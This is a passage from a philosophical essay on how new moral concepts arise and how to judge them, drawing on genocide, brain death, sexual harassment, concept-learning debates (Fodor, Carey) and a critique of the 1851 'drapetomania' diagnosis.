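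The word "genocide" spread quickly. In 1946 the United Nations General Assembly called genocide "a denial of the right of existence of entire human groups" and compared it to homicide, which denies an individual's right to live. On 9 December 1948 the Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention, which defines genocide as certain acts committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnical, racial or religious group. The acts include killing members of the group, preventing births and forcibly transferring children.

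The Convention allowed one state to accuse another of committing genocide against its own citizens, even in peacetime. At Nuremberg, the judges had convicted Nazi leaders of crimes against humanity only for acts connected with the war, which left out the persecution of German Jews before 1939. But the delegates who negotiated the Convention narrowed Lemkin's idea by leaving out political groups and most of what he had said about culture. A government that wipes out a language by closing schools may therefore be committing genocide in roughly Lemkin's sense but not under the Convention.

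### Brain death

Until the middle of the twentieth century, nobody needed to decide which organ's failure makes a person dead. If the heart stopped, the brain followed within minutes, and if the brain stopped controlling breathing, the heart soon stopped too. Mechanical ventilators then let doctors keep air moving through the lungs of a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working, and his heart would go on beating. In 1959 the French neurologists Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described 23 such patients. They called the condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma, but did not say that the patients were dead.

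Transplantation made the question urgent. Christiaan Barnard carried out the first human heart transplant in Cape Town in December 1967. A heart is most useful to a surgeon if blood is still flowing through it, yet by the accepted standard anyone with a beating heart was alive, and cutting it out would kill him. In May 1968 surgeons in Virginia took the heart of Bruce Tucker, a labourer with a severe head injury, without his family's consent. His brother sued. Nobody could yet point to an agreed standard by which Tucker had been dead. (A jury found for the surgeons four years later.)

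In August 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School published a report proposing irreversible coma as "a new criterion for death". The anaesthetist Henry Beecher chaired the committee, which included a lawyer, a theologian and a historian as well as doctors. They described a patient who does not respond even to intense pain, does not move, has no reflexes and does not breathe when the ventilator is off for three minutes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help confirm the finding. Doctors were to repeat the tests after at least 24 hours, and to rule out very low body temperature and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs.

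The committee gave two reasons for a new criterion: keeping these patients on ventilators burdened them, their families and hospitals that needed the beds, and the old criterion caused controversy over obtaining organs. Previously, a doctor could only say that such a patient would never recover and ask whether she might let him die. Under the new criterion, she could say that he was dead and then switch off the machine.

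Death is partly a moral concept, because declaring a patient dead changes what people may do. Doctors may stop treating him, his family may bury him, and no one can murder him any longer. The committee's reasons were largely about what these consequences should be, and the philosopher Hans Jonas objected for that reason. He thought doctors could stop ventilating a patient without first calling him dead, and that the new definition mainly served to make his organs available. Jonas would have kept the old concept and changed the rule about treatment. This is similar to the crew's option of saying that the barrier "divides" the ocean and then deciding whether they may divide it.

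### How new were they?

One could accept all three histories and still deny that anyone created a moral concept. In *The Idea of Moral Progress*, Moody-Adams (1999) argues that progress in moral belief consists in deepening our grasp of concepts we already have. She thinks that if a moral insight required a totally new concept, people could not understand it and it could not spread. She concludes that past societies failed morally because they refused to look critically at what they were doing, not because they were ignorant of new moral ideas.

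Much evidence supports the first part of this view. Lemkin built his word out of familiar parts, and the General Assembly explained it by comparison with homicide. Wood compared harassment to bad ventilation. If the Cornell group had coined a term with no connection to work, power or unwanted attention, people would not have known how to use it.

The claim about refusal is harder to accept as a general explanation. It may well describe the professor and some of the judges. But Farley's students had nothing to gain by overlooking what had happened to them, and they seem not to have seen the pattern until they compared experiences. Refusal also doesn't explain the case of brain death, since nobody before the 1950s had met a patient with a beating heart and no working brain.

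Zhou (2023), in *Conceptual Improvements*, discusses Moody-Adams's view in a study of how better concepts contribute to moral progress. In a later reply to Moody-Adams, Zhou and a co-author distinguish three kinds of improvement. People may deepen a concept they have, as when they come to think that justice is owed to animals as well as to human beings. They may create a concept, such as sexual harassment. Or they may get better at applying a concept without changing it. In one wartime case, villagers were discussing whether to throw a small Jewish girl, Renée Lindenberg, into a well. A woman said, "She's not a dog after all", and the girl lived. The villagers already had the concept of a human being, and the remark seems to have made them notice that it applied to her.

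The reply distinguishes deepening a concept from creating one by treating a concept as a small theory of whatever falls under it, including what is typical of it, what causes it and how it relates to other things. Deepening a concept revises an existing theory, while creating one requires a theory of a category that had none. The reply agrees with Moody-Adams that totally new concepts would be unintelligible, but argues that a concept can be new and still intelligible because people can express it in familiar terms without being able to reduce it to them. The thinking integers describe a half in much the same way.

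A defender of Moody-Adams could say that the concept of patriarchy, for example, is only a better understanding of unjust domination. One reply is that a general theory of domination would not include beliefs about the division of labour between the sexes or women's economic dependence. Another is that the more specific concept often comes first and changes the general one. The iPhone changed people's idea of a phone, and the concept of patriarchy similarly gave them reasons to revise their idea of domination, for instance by dropping the assumption that it requires physical force.

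That order of events seems right, but the test for a new concept is hard to apply. Farley thought that sexual harassment came from men's need to control women's labour. Freada Klein, a founder of the Massachusetts group, traced it to capitalism and racism as well as patriarchy, and the two argued about it in print. If beliefs about causes are part of the concept, Farley and Klein had different concepts and were not disagreeing about the same thing. It is more natural to say that they were. One could count only some beliefs as part of the concept, but whether a change revises an old concept or creates a new one will then depend on which beliefs are chosen.

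Brain death shows how hard it can be to tell a new concept from a deeper understanding of an old one. The Harvard committee said it was offering a new criterion for death, which sounds like a deeper understanding of the old concept. Jonas would have said it was replacing that concept with a different one, though he and the committee could agree about every fact of the patient's physiology.

The brain death case also raises doubt about whether moral understanding changes before practice does. Moody-Adams holds that progress in practice consists in acting on moral understandings that people have already deepened. Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* disputes this view. Whether or not brain death counts as progress, surgeons were already taking hearts for transplant before the committee reported, and the new criterion was partly an attempt to justify what they were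 doing.

### Does a new concept change what it describes?

Congdon thinks this dispute overlooks how new moral terms help to shape what they describe, which isn't already fully formed. In the APA Blog's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, where he summarises his book *Moral Articulation* (2024), he says the process starts with an experience that strikes someone as meaningful but that her existing concepts can't express. He calls the work of finding words and concepts for it moral articulation.

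A Syndicate symposium on the book describes a contrast Congdon takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A sailor who calls the sea tempestuous doesn't change it, but if she calls her own feelings tempestuous, they may change as she comes to see them that way. Articulations like this, as with descriptions, can be more or less faithful to their object, but they also transform it. Congdon thinks the object of moral articulation, at the most general level, is the human form of life, meaning what sort of creatures we are and what we need to live well.

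One of his examples comes from E. M. Forster's novel *Maurice*, in which two men in early twentieth-century England have no accepted words for their love and piece some together from scraps of speech and allusions to art. In the symposium, Kristina Gehrman adds that once they have these words, they can intend things they couldn't before, such as writing a love letter or being faithful. Similarly, in 1977 Yale students petitioned for a sexual harassment grievance procedure, which nobody could have requested in those terms five years earlier.

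Congdon allows that suffering, humiliation and domination existed before anyone named harassment, and that they justified criticism, so his view does not imply that harassment became wrong only once it was named. He denies only that all moral criticism must rest on something that never changes. As he reads Moody-Adams, she thinks people could always have condemned the subordination of women by appealing to justice, equality and dignity, but misread or ignored them. Congdon thinks the change went deeper, and that new concepts of work, sex and marriage made possible ways of living well that had not existed before.

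A realist could accept most of the history without accepting this conclusion. Perhaps naming a wrong changes what people can do about it without changing the wrong itself. That seems the better account of genocide. The Ottoman government destroyed Armenian communities in 1915, and when Lemkin introduced the word "genocide" decades later, it affected what their descendants could demand but not what the government had done. Congdon's view is more convincing about goods that depend on how people understand what they are doing, such as being faithful to someone.

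Brain death lies somewhere in between. In December 2013 doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead after complications from surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets families reject brain death on religious grounds, and she remained on a ventilator there until 2018. Each state issued her a death certificate, with different dates. Whether the people at her bedside were caring for a patient or ventilating a corpse depended on the concept of brain death, although the concept did not change her brain. If death is purely a biological matter, one of the two certificates had the wrong date, but if being dead is partly a matter of how others should treat someone, the concept helped to shape what it described.

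In the symposium, Linh Mac objects that Congdon distinguishes description from articulation too sharply. "Unwanted kisses", a phrase from Brownmiller's account of Wood's story, describes both the professor's behaviour and Wood's attitude to it, and is already fairly accurate. Mac thinks that if we ignore such phrases, we will exaggerate how little the victims understood. Congdon accepts that there are mixed cases, but replies that at the level of a whole society, both the behaviour and the attitude belong to the group that is interpreting itself.

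The ocean doesn't belong to any such group. Explorers looking for a word for what a probe does to it are much more like the sailor who calls the sea tempestuous. The word may change the explorers, perhaps so that they stop lowering probes, but it won't change what the probes were doing. Mark Hopwood raises a related point about Congdon's reliance on human nature. Congdon answers that "good" always means good for some kind of creature, and that focusing on human beings is a further step. This leaves room for the ocean to have a good of its own. But human beings articulate their form of life by living it, so they can't articulate the ocean's in the same way.

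### What the ocean doesn't provide

Wood and Lemkin both started from a complaint. Wood had fallen ill and left her job before anyone had a word for the reason, and Lemkin could draw on the decrees, reports from occupied Europe and his own loss. The explorers have nobody to tell them that something is wrong. One of them may feel uneasy as the gel closes around the probe, and her unease might be the start of an articulation in Congdon's sense. But she can't test it against her own life, as Sarachild's group could test a theory about women's lives, because no explorer has ever been studied with a probe.

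The explorers also have very little to compare, because there is only one ocean. Farley's students had worked in different places for different men, so whatever their stories had in common was unlikely to be due to one office. The explorers can compare one probe with another, but they can't tell which of the ocean's reactions are typical of living oceans and which are peculiar to this one.

Brain death is a less hopeful precedent than it might seem. The patients could not complain either, but the committee knew a great deal about them. Doctors understood how the heart, lungs and brain depend on one another, and they had seen thousands of ordinary deaths. They also knew what people use the concept of death for, such as deciding when to stop treatment and when to mourn. Anyone who wondered whether the new criterion was acceptable could ask how she would want doctors to treat her own body in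 that condition. The crew know why they want an answer about the barrier, but they don't know what the ocean stands to lose.

The closest precedent may be "speciesism", a word that the British psychologist Richard Ryder coined in 1970 and Singer made famous. People formed this concept on behalf of animals, so a new moral concept doesn't require victims who can describe their treatment. But Ryder modelled the word on "racism", and the people who took it up already knew what animal suffering was, since a pig's squeals and struggles are much like our own. The ocean reacts when a probe touches it, and the crew may in time find a pattern in its reactions. But they couldn't treat any of these reactions as a complaint without some idea of what the ocean had to complain about.

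## How can anyone reason towards a concept they do not have?

The crew seem to be stuck in a circle. To recognise the ocean's reactions as a complaint, they need some idea of what it has to complain about, but they hoped to get that idea from those reactions. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that anyone who tries to learn a concept faces a similar circle, and he concluded that nobody ever learns one.

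### Fodor's puzzle

Fodor set out the argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and gave a shorter version at a symposium thirty years later. Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, provide the transcript. In slightly different words, the argument is:

1. To learn a concept, a person has to form a hypothesis about what it stands for and then confirm it.
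2. Anyone who can think about a property already has the concept of that property.
3. The correct hypothesis about a concept mentions the property it stands for, so forming the hypothesis requires thinking about that property.
4. So nobody can learn a concept that she doesn't already have.

Fodor's example is the concept of a bachelor. To learn it, a child has to confirm that bachelors are unmarried men. But if she can think about unmarried men, she already has the concept and lacks only the word.

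The puzzle may not seem serious in this example, because the child has built a useful concept out of "unmarried" and "man". In the earlier version of his argument, Fodor allowed that people could learn concepts this way, but he argued that most everyday concepts are not combinations of simpler ones. If the crew can build the concept they need from ones they already have, they only have to find the right combination. McDowell's view of thick concepts suggests that no combination will work, which would make the puzzle more serious.

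Fodor at first concluded that the concepts behind nearly all single words are innate. At the symposium he said that this doesn't follow, because people might acquire concepts without learning them. Experience might trigger a concept without giving the person any evidence for it, as a gosling becomes attached to the first large moving thing it sees. So years of living beside the ocean might give the crew a new moral concept, but they wouldn't have reasoned their way to it. They would also have little reason to trust it over a concept another planet might have triggered.

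One reply accepts that learning is hypothesis testing but denies that it has to be circular. Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, points out that people can do by luck what they have no ability to do. Someone who doesn't know the combination of a safe may still open it by turning the dial at random. Similarly, if the mind generates some hypotheses at random, a learner may hit on one that she couldn't have formed on purpose, and then test it. This seems to avoid the circularity, but it would be a poor method for the crew, who would need a great deal of luck and a way to tell when they had been lucky.

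### How children learn what "seven" means

The psychologist Susan Carey denies that all learning is hypothesis testing. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), she describes another learning process, which she calls Quinian bootstrapping after W. V. Quine. Her main example is how children learn to count.

Babies can keep track of three or four objects at once, and they can tell roughly how large a bigger group is. Toddlers also learn the difference between "a dog" and "some dogs". But on Carey's account, none of these abilities lets a child think of exactly seven things. Tracking stops at three or four objects, estimating is too rough to distinguish ten from eleven, and knowing singular from plural only separates very small sets from larger ones.

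Shortly after their second birthday, many American children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" while pointing at objects. At first the words are placeholders, symbols whose only meaning comes from their relations to one another. The child knows that "six" comes after "five", but she learns no more about quantity from the list than she would from "a, b, c, d".

The child separately learns what the first few number words mean. For months she may know that "one" applies to a single thing while taking every other number word to mean roughly "some". She works out "two" about seven to nine months later, and then "three" and "four", probably by matching each word to a remembered model of a small set. At this stage she can hand over two crackers when asked, but if asked for five, she gives a handful.

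Eventually she notices that when she counts three things, the last word she says is also her word for how many there are. This prompts her to compare the order of the words in the list with the order of the small sets, where each set has one more member than the set before. She concludes by analogy that if a number word stands for *n* things, the next word in the list stands for *n* + 1. "Seven" now means exactly seven to her, although she had no way of thinking about exactly seven when she first said the word.

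Scientists do something similar, but they have to invent their own placeholders. Johannes Kepler suspected that the sun made the planets move, and he called whatever did this *vis motrix*, or moving force. He developed the idea by comparing the force with light and magnetism. It was a precursor to Newton's gravity, although Kepler was wrong about what the force explained. In Newton's theory, a planet needs no force to keep moving, and the sun's gravity explains why its path bends. A placeholder can therefore be useful even if the description that introduced it is partly wrong.

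Bootstrapping can also split a concept in two. Many children have a single idea of heaviness that combines weight and density. They will say that a grain of rice weighs nothing, and then have to explain how fifty grains can weigh something. A teacher can give them the formula that density is weight divided by volume, but at first they have no separate ideas of weight and density to attach to the words. They acquire these by working back and forth between the formula, measurements and drawings of boxes containing different numbers of dots. People's idea of killing may similarly combine stopping a body from living with destroying the organisation that made it what it was.

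Carey's examples come from mathematics and natural science. *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (Carey, 2004) does list "moral systems" among the things that only human beings create, but this doesn't show that her account applies to new moral concepts.

### Does the last step assume what it should explain?

The child's conclusion about number words goes well beyond her evidence. Everything she has learned about "one" to "four" would also be true if "five" and every later word meant "more than four". To prefer the right rule, she apparently has to be able to think of it. Rey (2014) therefore objects in *Innate and Learned* that analogy and bootstrapping presuppose the expressive power that Carey uses them to explain. He distinguishes possessing a concept from manifesting it, where manifesting a concept means having it available for use in thought. He argues that bootstrapping may make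 a concept manifest, but only if the mind already had the resources to express it.

Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, replies that this sense of "possess" is empty. If people possess every concept they could end up using, then newborn babies possess the concepts of a quark and of democracy, and there is nothing left to dispute. She wants to explain how someone becomes able to use a concept they couldn't use before. She also says that she doesn't have to show that the child's leap is justified, only explain why the child makes that leap and not another. Her answer is that the two orderings the child is comparing leave the child few options.

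Her most striking evidence comes from Alex, an African grey parrot whom Irene Pepperberg trained for over thirty years. Pepperberg had taught him to use "one" to "six" for sets of those sizes. She then taught him names for the written numerals 7 and 8 without showing him sets of seven or eight things. All he learned about their size was that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 is bigger than 7. But the first time an experimenter showed him seven objects and asked how many there were, he said "seven". With eight objects he said "seven" and at once corrected himself. Carey calls his inference "wildly unwarranted", since 7 could have meant any number above six, but also sensible, because each of his earlier numerals had been one more than another.

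Alex's success is good evidence that an animal can work out the meaning of a new symbol without testing hypotheses against feedback, but weaker evidence that the meaning was new to him. Carey acknowledges that nobody knows which mental representations of number Alex used, so Rey could say that Alex could already represent seven things and only learned what to call them.

It may not matter much to the crew who is right, because even if their minds contain everything they need to build the missing concept, they still have to build it. *End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule, 2025) distinguishes what a mind could express in theory from what it can express in practice. Anyone who can read music could in theory write down every melody that anyone will ever compose, but it would be odd to tell her that she already knows them all.

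Carey's decision to leave justification aside is a bigger problem. Children who leap to the rule about number words are right because adults made the list to fit that rule, and adults correct any child who leaps to a different one. The crew's leap could be just as natural and still be wrong. The crew members are more like Kepler, who had to propose his own placeholder, but unlike them, he could check his ideas against the positions of the planets.

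### Acting for a value before one can see it

Bootstrapping takes years in the historical cases Carey describes, so people need some reason to begin and to keep going. The crew can't yet see the value of what they are trying to understand, which would otherwise be the obvious reason. The philosopher Agnes Callard discusses the same difficulty in ordinary life. In an interview in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), she asks how people get themselves to care about things they don't yet care about.

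In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard gives the example of a student who takes a class in order to learn to appreciate classical music. The student can't fully explain her choice by the value of the music, because she doesn't yet hear what is good about it. Wanting an easy grade doesn't explain it either, because that reason would be just as good if the music went on boring her. Callard argues that the student acts on a different kind of reason, which she calls proleptic, from a Greek word for anticipation. The student partly grasps the value of music, knows that her grasp is defective and wants to improve it. She may have to promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony, but she would give up the chocolate if it stopped her from listening.

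Wolfson (2024) finds this more baffling than enlightening. In *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, he agrees that Callard describes a real phenomenon, but complains that her aspirants seem to have no desire for what they pursue, only an intellectual respect for it. The complaint seems fair, since many real students sign up because they heard a piece they liked and want to hear more. Such a student needs no special kind of reason at first, only an ordinary liking that changes as she learns.

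The crew fit Callard's description better than most music students do. An explorer who feels uneasy as the gel closes around the probe enjoys nothing about the ocean that she could want more of. She suspects that something there matters and that she can't see it yet, and that suspicion can be a good enough reason to spend an evening going over the records.

But the student has help that the explorer lacks. She has a teacher, and many people who already love this music can tell her what to listen for. Their love is evidence that there is something to appreciate. Nobody has yet come to appreciate whatever matters in the ocean, and it may contain nothing that matters. The explorer's mistakes could also do more damage. The student only wastes some evenings if the music turns out to be worthless, but an explorer who learns by lowering probes could harm the ocean.

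### Looking again

In an essay in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), the British philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch describes a mother, M, whose moral understanding improves without any outward action. M thinks that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, noisy and tiresomely juvenile, though she behaves very correctly and never lets her opinion show. Murdoch supposes that the couple have moved abroad, or that D has died, so that any change must take place in M's mind.

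M is intelligent and capable of self-criticism. She tells herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and she decides to look again instead of holding on to her grievance. As she thinks about D, she gradually comes to see her as refreshingly simple, spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Murdoch calls what M is doing "attention", a word she takes from the French philosopher Simone Weil, and describes it as a just and loving gaze at an individual.

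M may only be talking herself into a more comfortable view, and Murdoch admits that in a real case it could be hard to tell. Her example assumes that M's second view is more accurate, so it shows what moral progress by attention would be like, but it doesn't show how M could be sure she had made any.

It is also not obvious that M acquires a new concept. She knew what "simple" and "spontaneous" meant before she met D, and has only found words that fit D better, much as the villagers did when they saw that Renée Lindenberg was a human being. Murdoch would say that this underestimates the change. She thinks people's moral concepts deepen over a lifetime, so that someone's idea of courage at forty differs from her idea of it at twenty. But even a much deeper idea of youthfulness is still a way of understanding people.

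The crew can learn from M's suspicion of herself. Her jealousy distorted what she saw, and meeting D more often might have made it worse. The crew have come a long way and want a discovery, so they may be too ready to see the ocean as a specimen. Or they may be lonely and too ready to see it as company. They can correct for these wishes without touching the ocean, by rereading their old notes and asking which descriptions they wrote because they wanted them to be true.

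### A word for what the ocean loses

A simple way to start would be to point. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, argue that people can learn new basic concepts without bootstrapping. Carey (2011), in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, describes one such way, which she attributes to them. Someone who already has the general idea of a natural kind can see an unfamiliar animal and think of "the same kind of thing as that". But the crew don't know which part of what they see to point at. When the gel closes around the probe, they may be looking at an injury, its repair or something unrelated to either.

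Suppose they coin a word, "vell", for whatever is lost when someone breaks the ocean up. They don't know what vell is, or even whether it exists. But Kepler didn't know what his moving force was either, and the Cornell group chose the term "sexual harassment" before agreeing on what caused the behavior.

The crew can do little with a single undefined word. The words in the count list got their first meaning from their order, so the crew need some relations for vell too. They might propose that the ocean never loses less vell from a wider break than from a narrower one inside it, that it can lose vell even if all of its gel goes on living, and that it loses none when patterns dissolve by themselves after a few weeks. The crew should write these guesses down, because they may have to keep track of them for years.

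Next they compare vell with losses that they understand. When a community scatters, its language may die out even though every speaker survives. When a man has amnesia, his body lives on but he can no longer draw on his past. When a conversation ends, usually nobody has lost anything they should have kept. Each comparison suggests something different to look for. If breaking up the ocean is like amnesia, new patterns should no longer follow from earlier ones, even after the parts merge again. If it is like the end of a conversation, the old patterns will be gone, but the ocean should form new ones as richly as before.

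The crew might find out without building a barrier if an eruption threw up a ridge that cut off part of the ocean for a year. Suppose a slow pattern used to cross the whole planet, and each crossing differed in ways that depended on the one before. After the ridge wears away and the gel merges, the crossings resume but show no trace of those from before the eruption. This would favour the comparison with amnesia.

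Later the crew find that a small division elsewhere left the sequence intact, while a temperature change that divided nothing destroyed it. This gives them reason to stop defining vell as what the ocean loses when it is broken up. They could instead use the word for the way the ocean's past shapes what it does next, and treat division as one of several things that can damage it. They would then have separated being divided from being cut off from one's past, as children separate weight from density. They had treated the two ideas as one because both so often happen when an animal dies.

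Vell would then be a fairly good descriptive concept, but less clearly a moral one, since the crew would still have to say why it matters if the ocean loses its vell. So far, their only reason to think it matters is the comparison with amnesia. We mind amnesia because a man who has it can't recognise his wife or finish what he began, but the ocean has no family and, as far as anyone knows, no projects. Without those features, the comparison may leave out everything that makes amnesia bad.

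The crew could look for a better comparison, but every loss people understand is a loss to human beings or to creatures somewhat like them. Learners also tend to fit new material into the concepts they already have. Carey reports that children first interpret fractions as if they were whole numbers, and that half of the college-bound American students who take the SAT don't understand fractions and decimals, even after years of lessons from people who do. The crew have no such teachers. They might study vell for decades as a kind of memory and never notice what the comparison made them overlook.

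Studying the ocean may not correct the crew's judgment either. They can learn from its patterns that they were wrong about what follows a division, but perhaps not that they were wrong to mind, or not to mind. A second crew that studied the same records but started from the comparison with a conversation would agree that the eruption ended one long sequence and that another began, and might see nothing to regret in that. Both crews could predict the next crossing equally well and still disagree about whether to build the barrier.

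## What shows that a new moral concept is an improvement?

Suppose the crew who compared the ocean's loss to amnesia win the argument, and a century later every colonist uses "vell" as a moral concept. The colonists will probably think that the first explorers, who worried only about pain and killing, had not yet understood the ocean. If the other crew win, the colonists will think much the same about anyone who mourned a change in a gel. In either case, they will see their history as progress.

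### Drift that looks like progress

If people judge past values by how close they were to their own, history would look like moral progress even if values had changed at random. Suppose a society's values lie on a line, and each century a coin toss moves them one step left or right. The typical distance (the square root of the average squared distance) between an observer's values and those of people who lived *k* centuries before her is √*k* steps. That is three steps for nine centuries ago, two for four centuries ago and one for one century ago. On average, she will see past values steadily approach her own. An observer living at any other time would also see values approach her own, even though hers might be quite different.

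A realist can reply that moral change doesn't look random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* reports an argument by Michael Huemer, who points to a sharp decline in torture, slavery, war and capital punishment. He thinks the best explanation for this recent and coherent shift towards liberal values is that those values are true. The pattern is decent evidence against pure chance, since separate societies changing at random would not all move the same way. But societies also copy and conquer one another, and growing wealth might push many of them in the same direction whether or not that direction is right.

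One could also measure progress against a list of changes we feel sure were improvements, such as the abolition of slavery, but Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, warn against treating any such list as final. People have often been wrong about morality, and we have no reason to believe that the causes of their errors no longer affect us. A realist who relies on today's list has to make the doubtful assumption that we already know all the moral facts, and a constructivist has to make the equally doubtful assumption that our reasoning is already close to ideal.

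Measuring progress by an ideal society doesn't avoid the problem. Buchanan and Powell borrow a dilemma from the philosopher Gerald Gaus. If the ideal is close to our own society, it may share faults we can't see. If it is very different, we know too little about it to be sure that anyone would live well there. They therefore treat every account of moral progress, including their own, as provisional. They also suspect that a better concept is only a gain in understanding until it improves people's conduct, motives or character. On that view, a crew who understood vell perfectly but kept destroying it would not have made moral progress.

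### A disease of running away

We can try the main tests on two terms, "sexual harassment" and "drapetomania". Nearly everyone now thinks that the first was an improvement and the second was not. That agreement reflects present values, so it can't be the only basis for judging the tests. It also matters whether a test could have told the two apart when each was new.

In 1851 the physician Samuel Cartwright reported to the medical association of Louisiana that enslaved people who ran away were suffering from a disease. He called it drapetomania, from the Greek words for a runaway and for madness. He said medical authorities did not know of the disease, but planters and overseers knew its main symptom, running away. He thought masters caused it by treating slaves either as equals or with cruelty. To prevent it, he recommended giving slaves decent food and housing, keeping them strictly submissive,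 and whipping those who became sulky without cause.

Cartwright presented drapetomania as a medical diagnosis, but it also changed the moral significance of running away. When someone runs away, we normally take it as evidence that she objects to how others are treating her. A doctor who diagnosed drapetomania could see her running away as a symptom instead.

### Explaining why the old view failed

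Alasdair MacIntyre's 1977 essay *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative, and the Philosophy of Science* begins with Hamlet, who comes home to find his father dead and his mother married to his uncle. He no longer knows how to interpret what the people around him do. A person in such a crisis needs a new story that explains both how he could sensibly have held his old beliefs and how they could have misled him so badly.

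MacIntyre applied the same idea to science and later to whole moral traditions. A new scheme is better than an old one if it solves problems the old one couldn't, explains why the old one couldn't, and keeps enough of the old one's central beliefs to count as continuing it. He compares schemes with each other because he rejects the idea of facts independent of every tradition (Lutz 2019, *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*).

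Charles Taylor's *Explanation and Practical Reason* illustrates the test with an example from physics that MacIntyre also used. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves without a mover, but they could not say what keeps a cannonball going after it leaves the cannon. Philosophers in Padua looked in vain for something that kept pushing it. Theories based on inertia dropped the assumption that continued motion needs a cause. They explained both the cannonball's motion and why the Paduans had been searching for a mover that didn't exist. Nobody could argue as convincingly that going from Galileo back to Aristotle would be an improvement. This asymmetry distinguishes the change from a random walk, in which each step could just as well have gone the other way.

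"Sexual harassment" passes this test fairly easily. While people treated a boss's advances as a personal matter, they could not explain why so many women were leaving jobs for similar personal reasons. The new concept connected the cases and explained why nobody had connected them before, since each woman had thought the trouble was hers alone and had told no one. People could also adopt it while keeping their familiar beliefs about what an employer may demand of a worker. Someone who went back to the old view would have to treat all those similar stories as a coincidence.

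But a defender of slavery could have claimed that drapetomania passes too. He believed that slaves were content, so he had trouble explaining why some ran away. The disease gave him an explanation, and he could say the problem had seemed hard because medical authorities had never recognised the disease. It also fitted well with his other beliefs about slavery. If anything, the demand for continuity favours Cartwright over the abolitionists, who wanted planters to give up most of what they believed about slavery.

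The comparison with physics gives a better result. Drapetomania resembles the mover that the Paduans were looking for. It answers what makes contented people run away, but that question arises only if one assumes that they were contented. An abolitionist could reject the assumption. If people generally don't want to be owned, running away needs no special cause. The abolitionist's view also explains why a planter would feel the need for one, since otherwise he would have to admit that his slaves had a reason to leave. Cartwright conceded that cruelty made slaves run away, which is hard to distinguish from saying that it gave them a reason to.

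Both explanations were available in 1851, so anyone willing to compare them could have used MacIntyre's test. But a planter could also skip the comparison, check the new disease only against his own scheme, and find that it fitted.

### Removing an error

Taylor goes further than MacIntyre and argues that we can sometimes know that a change of view is a gain from how it came about, before we compare how well the two views perform. He imagines Joe, who isn't sure whether he loves Anne because he also resents her and assumes that nobody can feel both. Once Joe sees that the two feelings are compatible, he is confident that he loves her. He trusts his new view because he reached it by clearing up a confusion. Resolving a contradiction or noticing a relevant consideration that one had ignored can also show that a change of view is a gain.

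When the women in Farley's class compared experiences, they corrected a definite mistake in this way, and could say what it was.

People can feel that they have corrected a mistake when they haven't. A slave owner who used to think of runaways as wicked might read Cartwright and conclude that they were ill. He might feel that he had become more humane, and sincerely report that he had stopped confusing disease with vice. Taylor's argument works only if the person has really removed an error, so we still have to find out what was true.

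Taylor's account of moral argument suggests how to tell whether a new moral concept is an improvement. He thinks it is hopeless to argue people out of a basic moral principle they hold without confusion or doubt. But people who defend atrocities rarely reject the basic principles. Even the Nazis, he points out, did not openly attack the rule against killing other human beings. They claimed their victims were not of the same species, had committed terrible crimes, or were a mortal danger to others. Taylor calls this special pleading and says such claims barely stand up to calm examination.

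Drapetomania is a clear case of special pleading. Americans in 1851 did not normally consider wanting to escape captivity a sign of illness, and they admired stories of white sailors who had escaped from slavery in North Africa. To treat an enslaved person's escape differently, Cartwright needed something wrong with her that was not wrong with the sailors, and his main evidence for it was that she had run away. The landscape architect Frederick Law Olmsted mocked the theory in 1856 by noting that white servants bound by contract had often run away too, so perhaps the disease had started in Europe and traders had carried it to Africa. His joke can be turned into a test by removing the group's name from the description and asking whether anyone would still accept the concept.

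The employers' defence of harassment fails in the same way. They said a boss's demands were a personal matter, but they would hardly have said that about a boss who threatened to dismiss a man for refusing to lend him money.

Some moral changes need no new principle. Taylor discusses the public torture and execution of a parricide in the mid-eighteenth century, which Michel Foucault describes at the start of *Discipline and Punish*. The spectators thought that pain mattered, but also that so terrible a crime had upset an order in the universe, which only a terrible punishment could restore. Once people stopped believing in that order, nothing outweighed their existing reason to avoid causing pain.

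Utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill worried that arguments of this kind are conservative, because they start from what the other person already accepts. Taylor replies that much of what people accept is implicit, and that arguing can bring it out. This reply is fair when both sides have the relevant idea in some form, but weaker when the concept is missing altogether, since there may be nothing implicit to bring out.

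### Meeting a need

MacIntyre and Taylor look back from a new concept to the old one. Queloz (2026), in *Needs of the Mind*, starts from the situation people are in and asks what concepts they need for it. People can need a concept without knowing it, so a need is different from a want. Such needs arise from a combination of concerns, capacities and circumstances. Women at work in the 1970s cared about keeping their jobs without submitting to their bosses. One woman could do little against her boss, but several could compare notes and go to court. Most of the people who decided whom to hire and promote were men. If anyone could have left for an equally good job the next day, women would have needed the concept of sexual harassment less.

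This approach has the advantage, for cases like the ocean, that we can ask whether a concept fits before it has a history. Queloz designed the approach for predicaments that may have no precedent.

But slaveholders had needs too. They cared about keeping their labour force and thinking well of themselves, they couldn't guard everyone at night, and some of them lived within reach of a free state. A concept that turned escape into an illness suited that situation. One could reply that they only wanted such a concept, and that to prevent escapes they needed to know why people left, which the diagnosis hid. This is a good reply, but hiding the reason may have been what let them go on owning people with a clear conscience.

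So the test has to exclude some concerns, such as the wish to own people without feeling guilty, or include the needs of the people the concept is applied to. Either change would give the right answer about drapetomania. But a slaveholder in 1851 would have rejected both, and we have to draw on other moral beliefs to defend them. In *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, Queloz looks for reasons to adopt or abandon a concept, but such reasons are no more neutral than the concerns they rest on.

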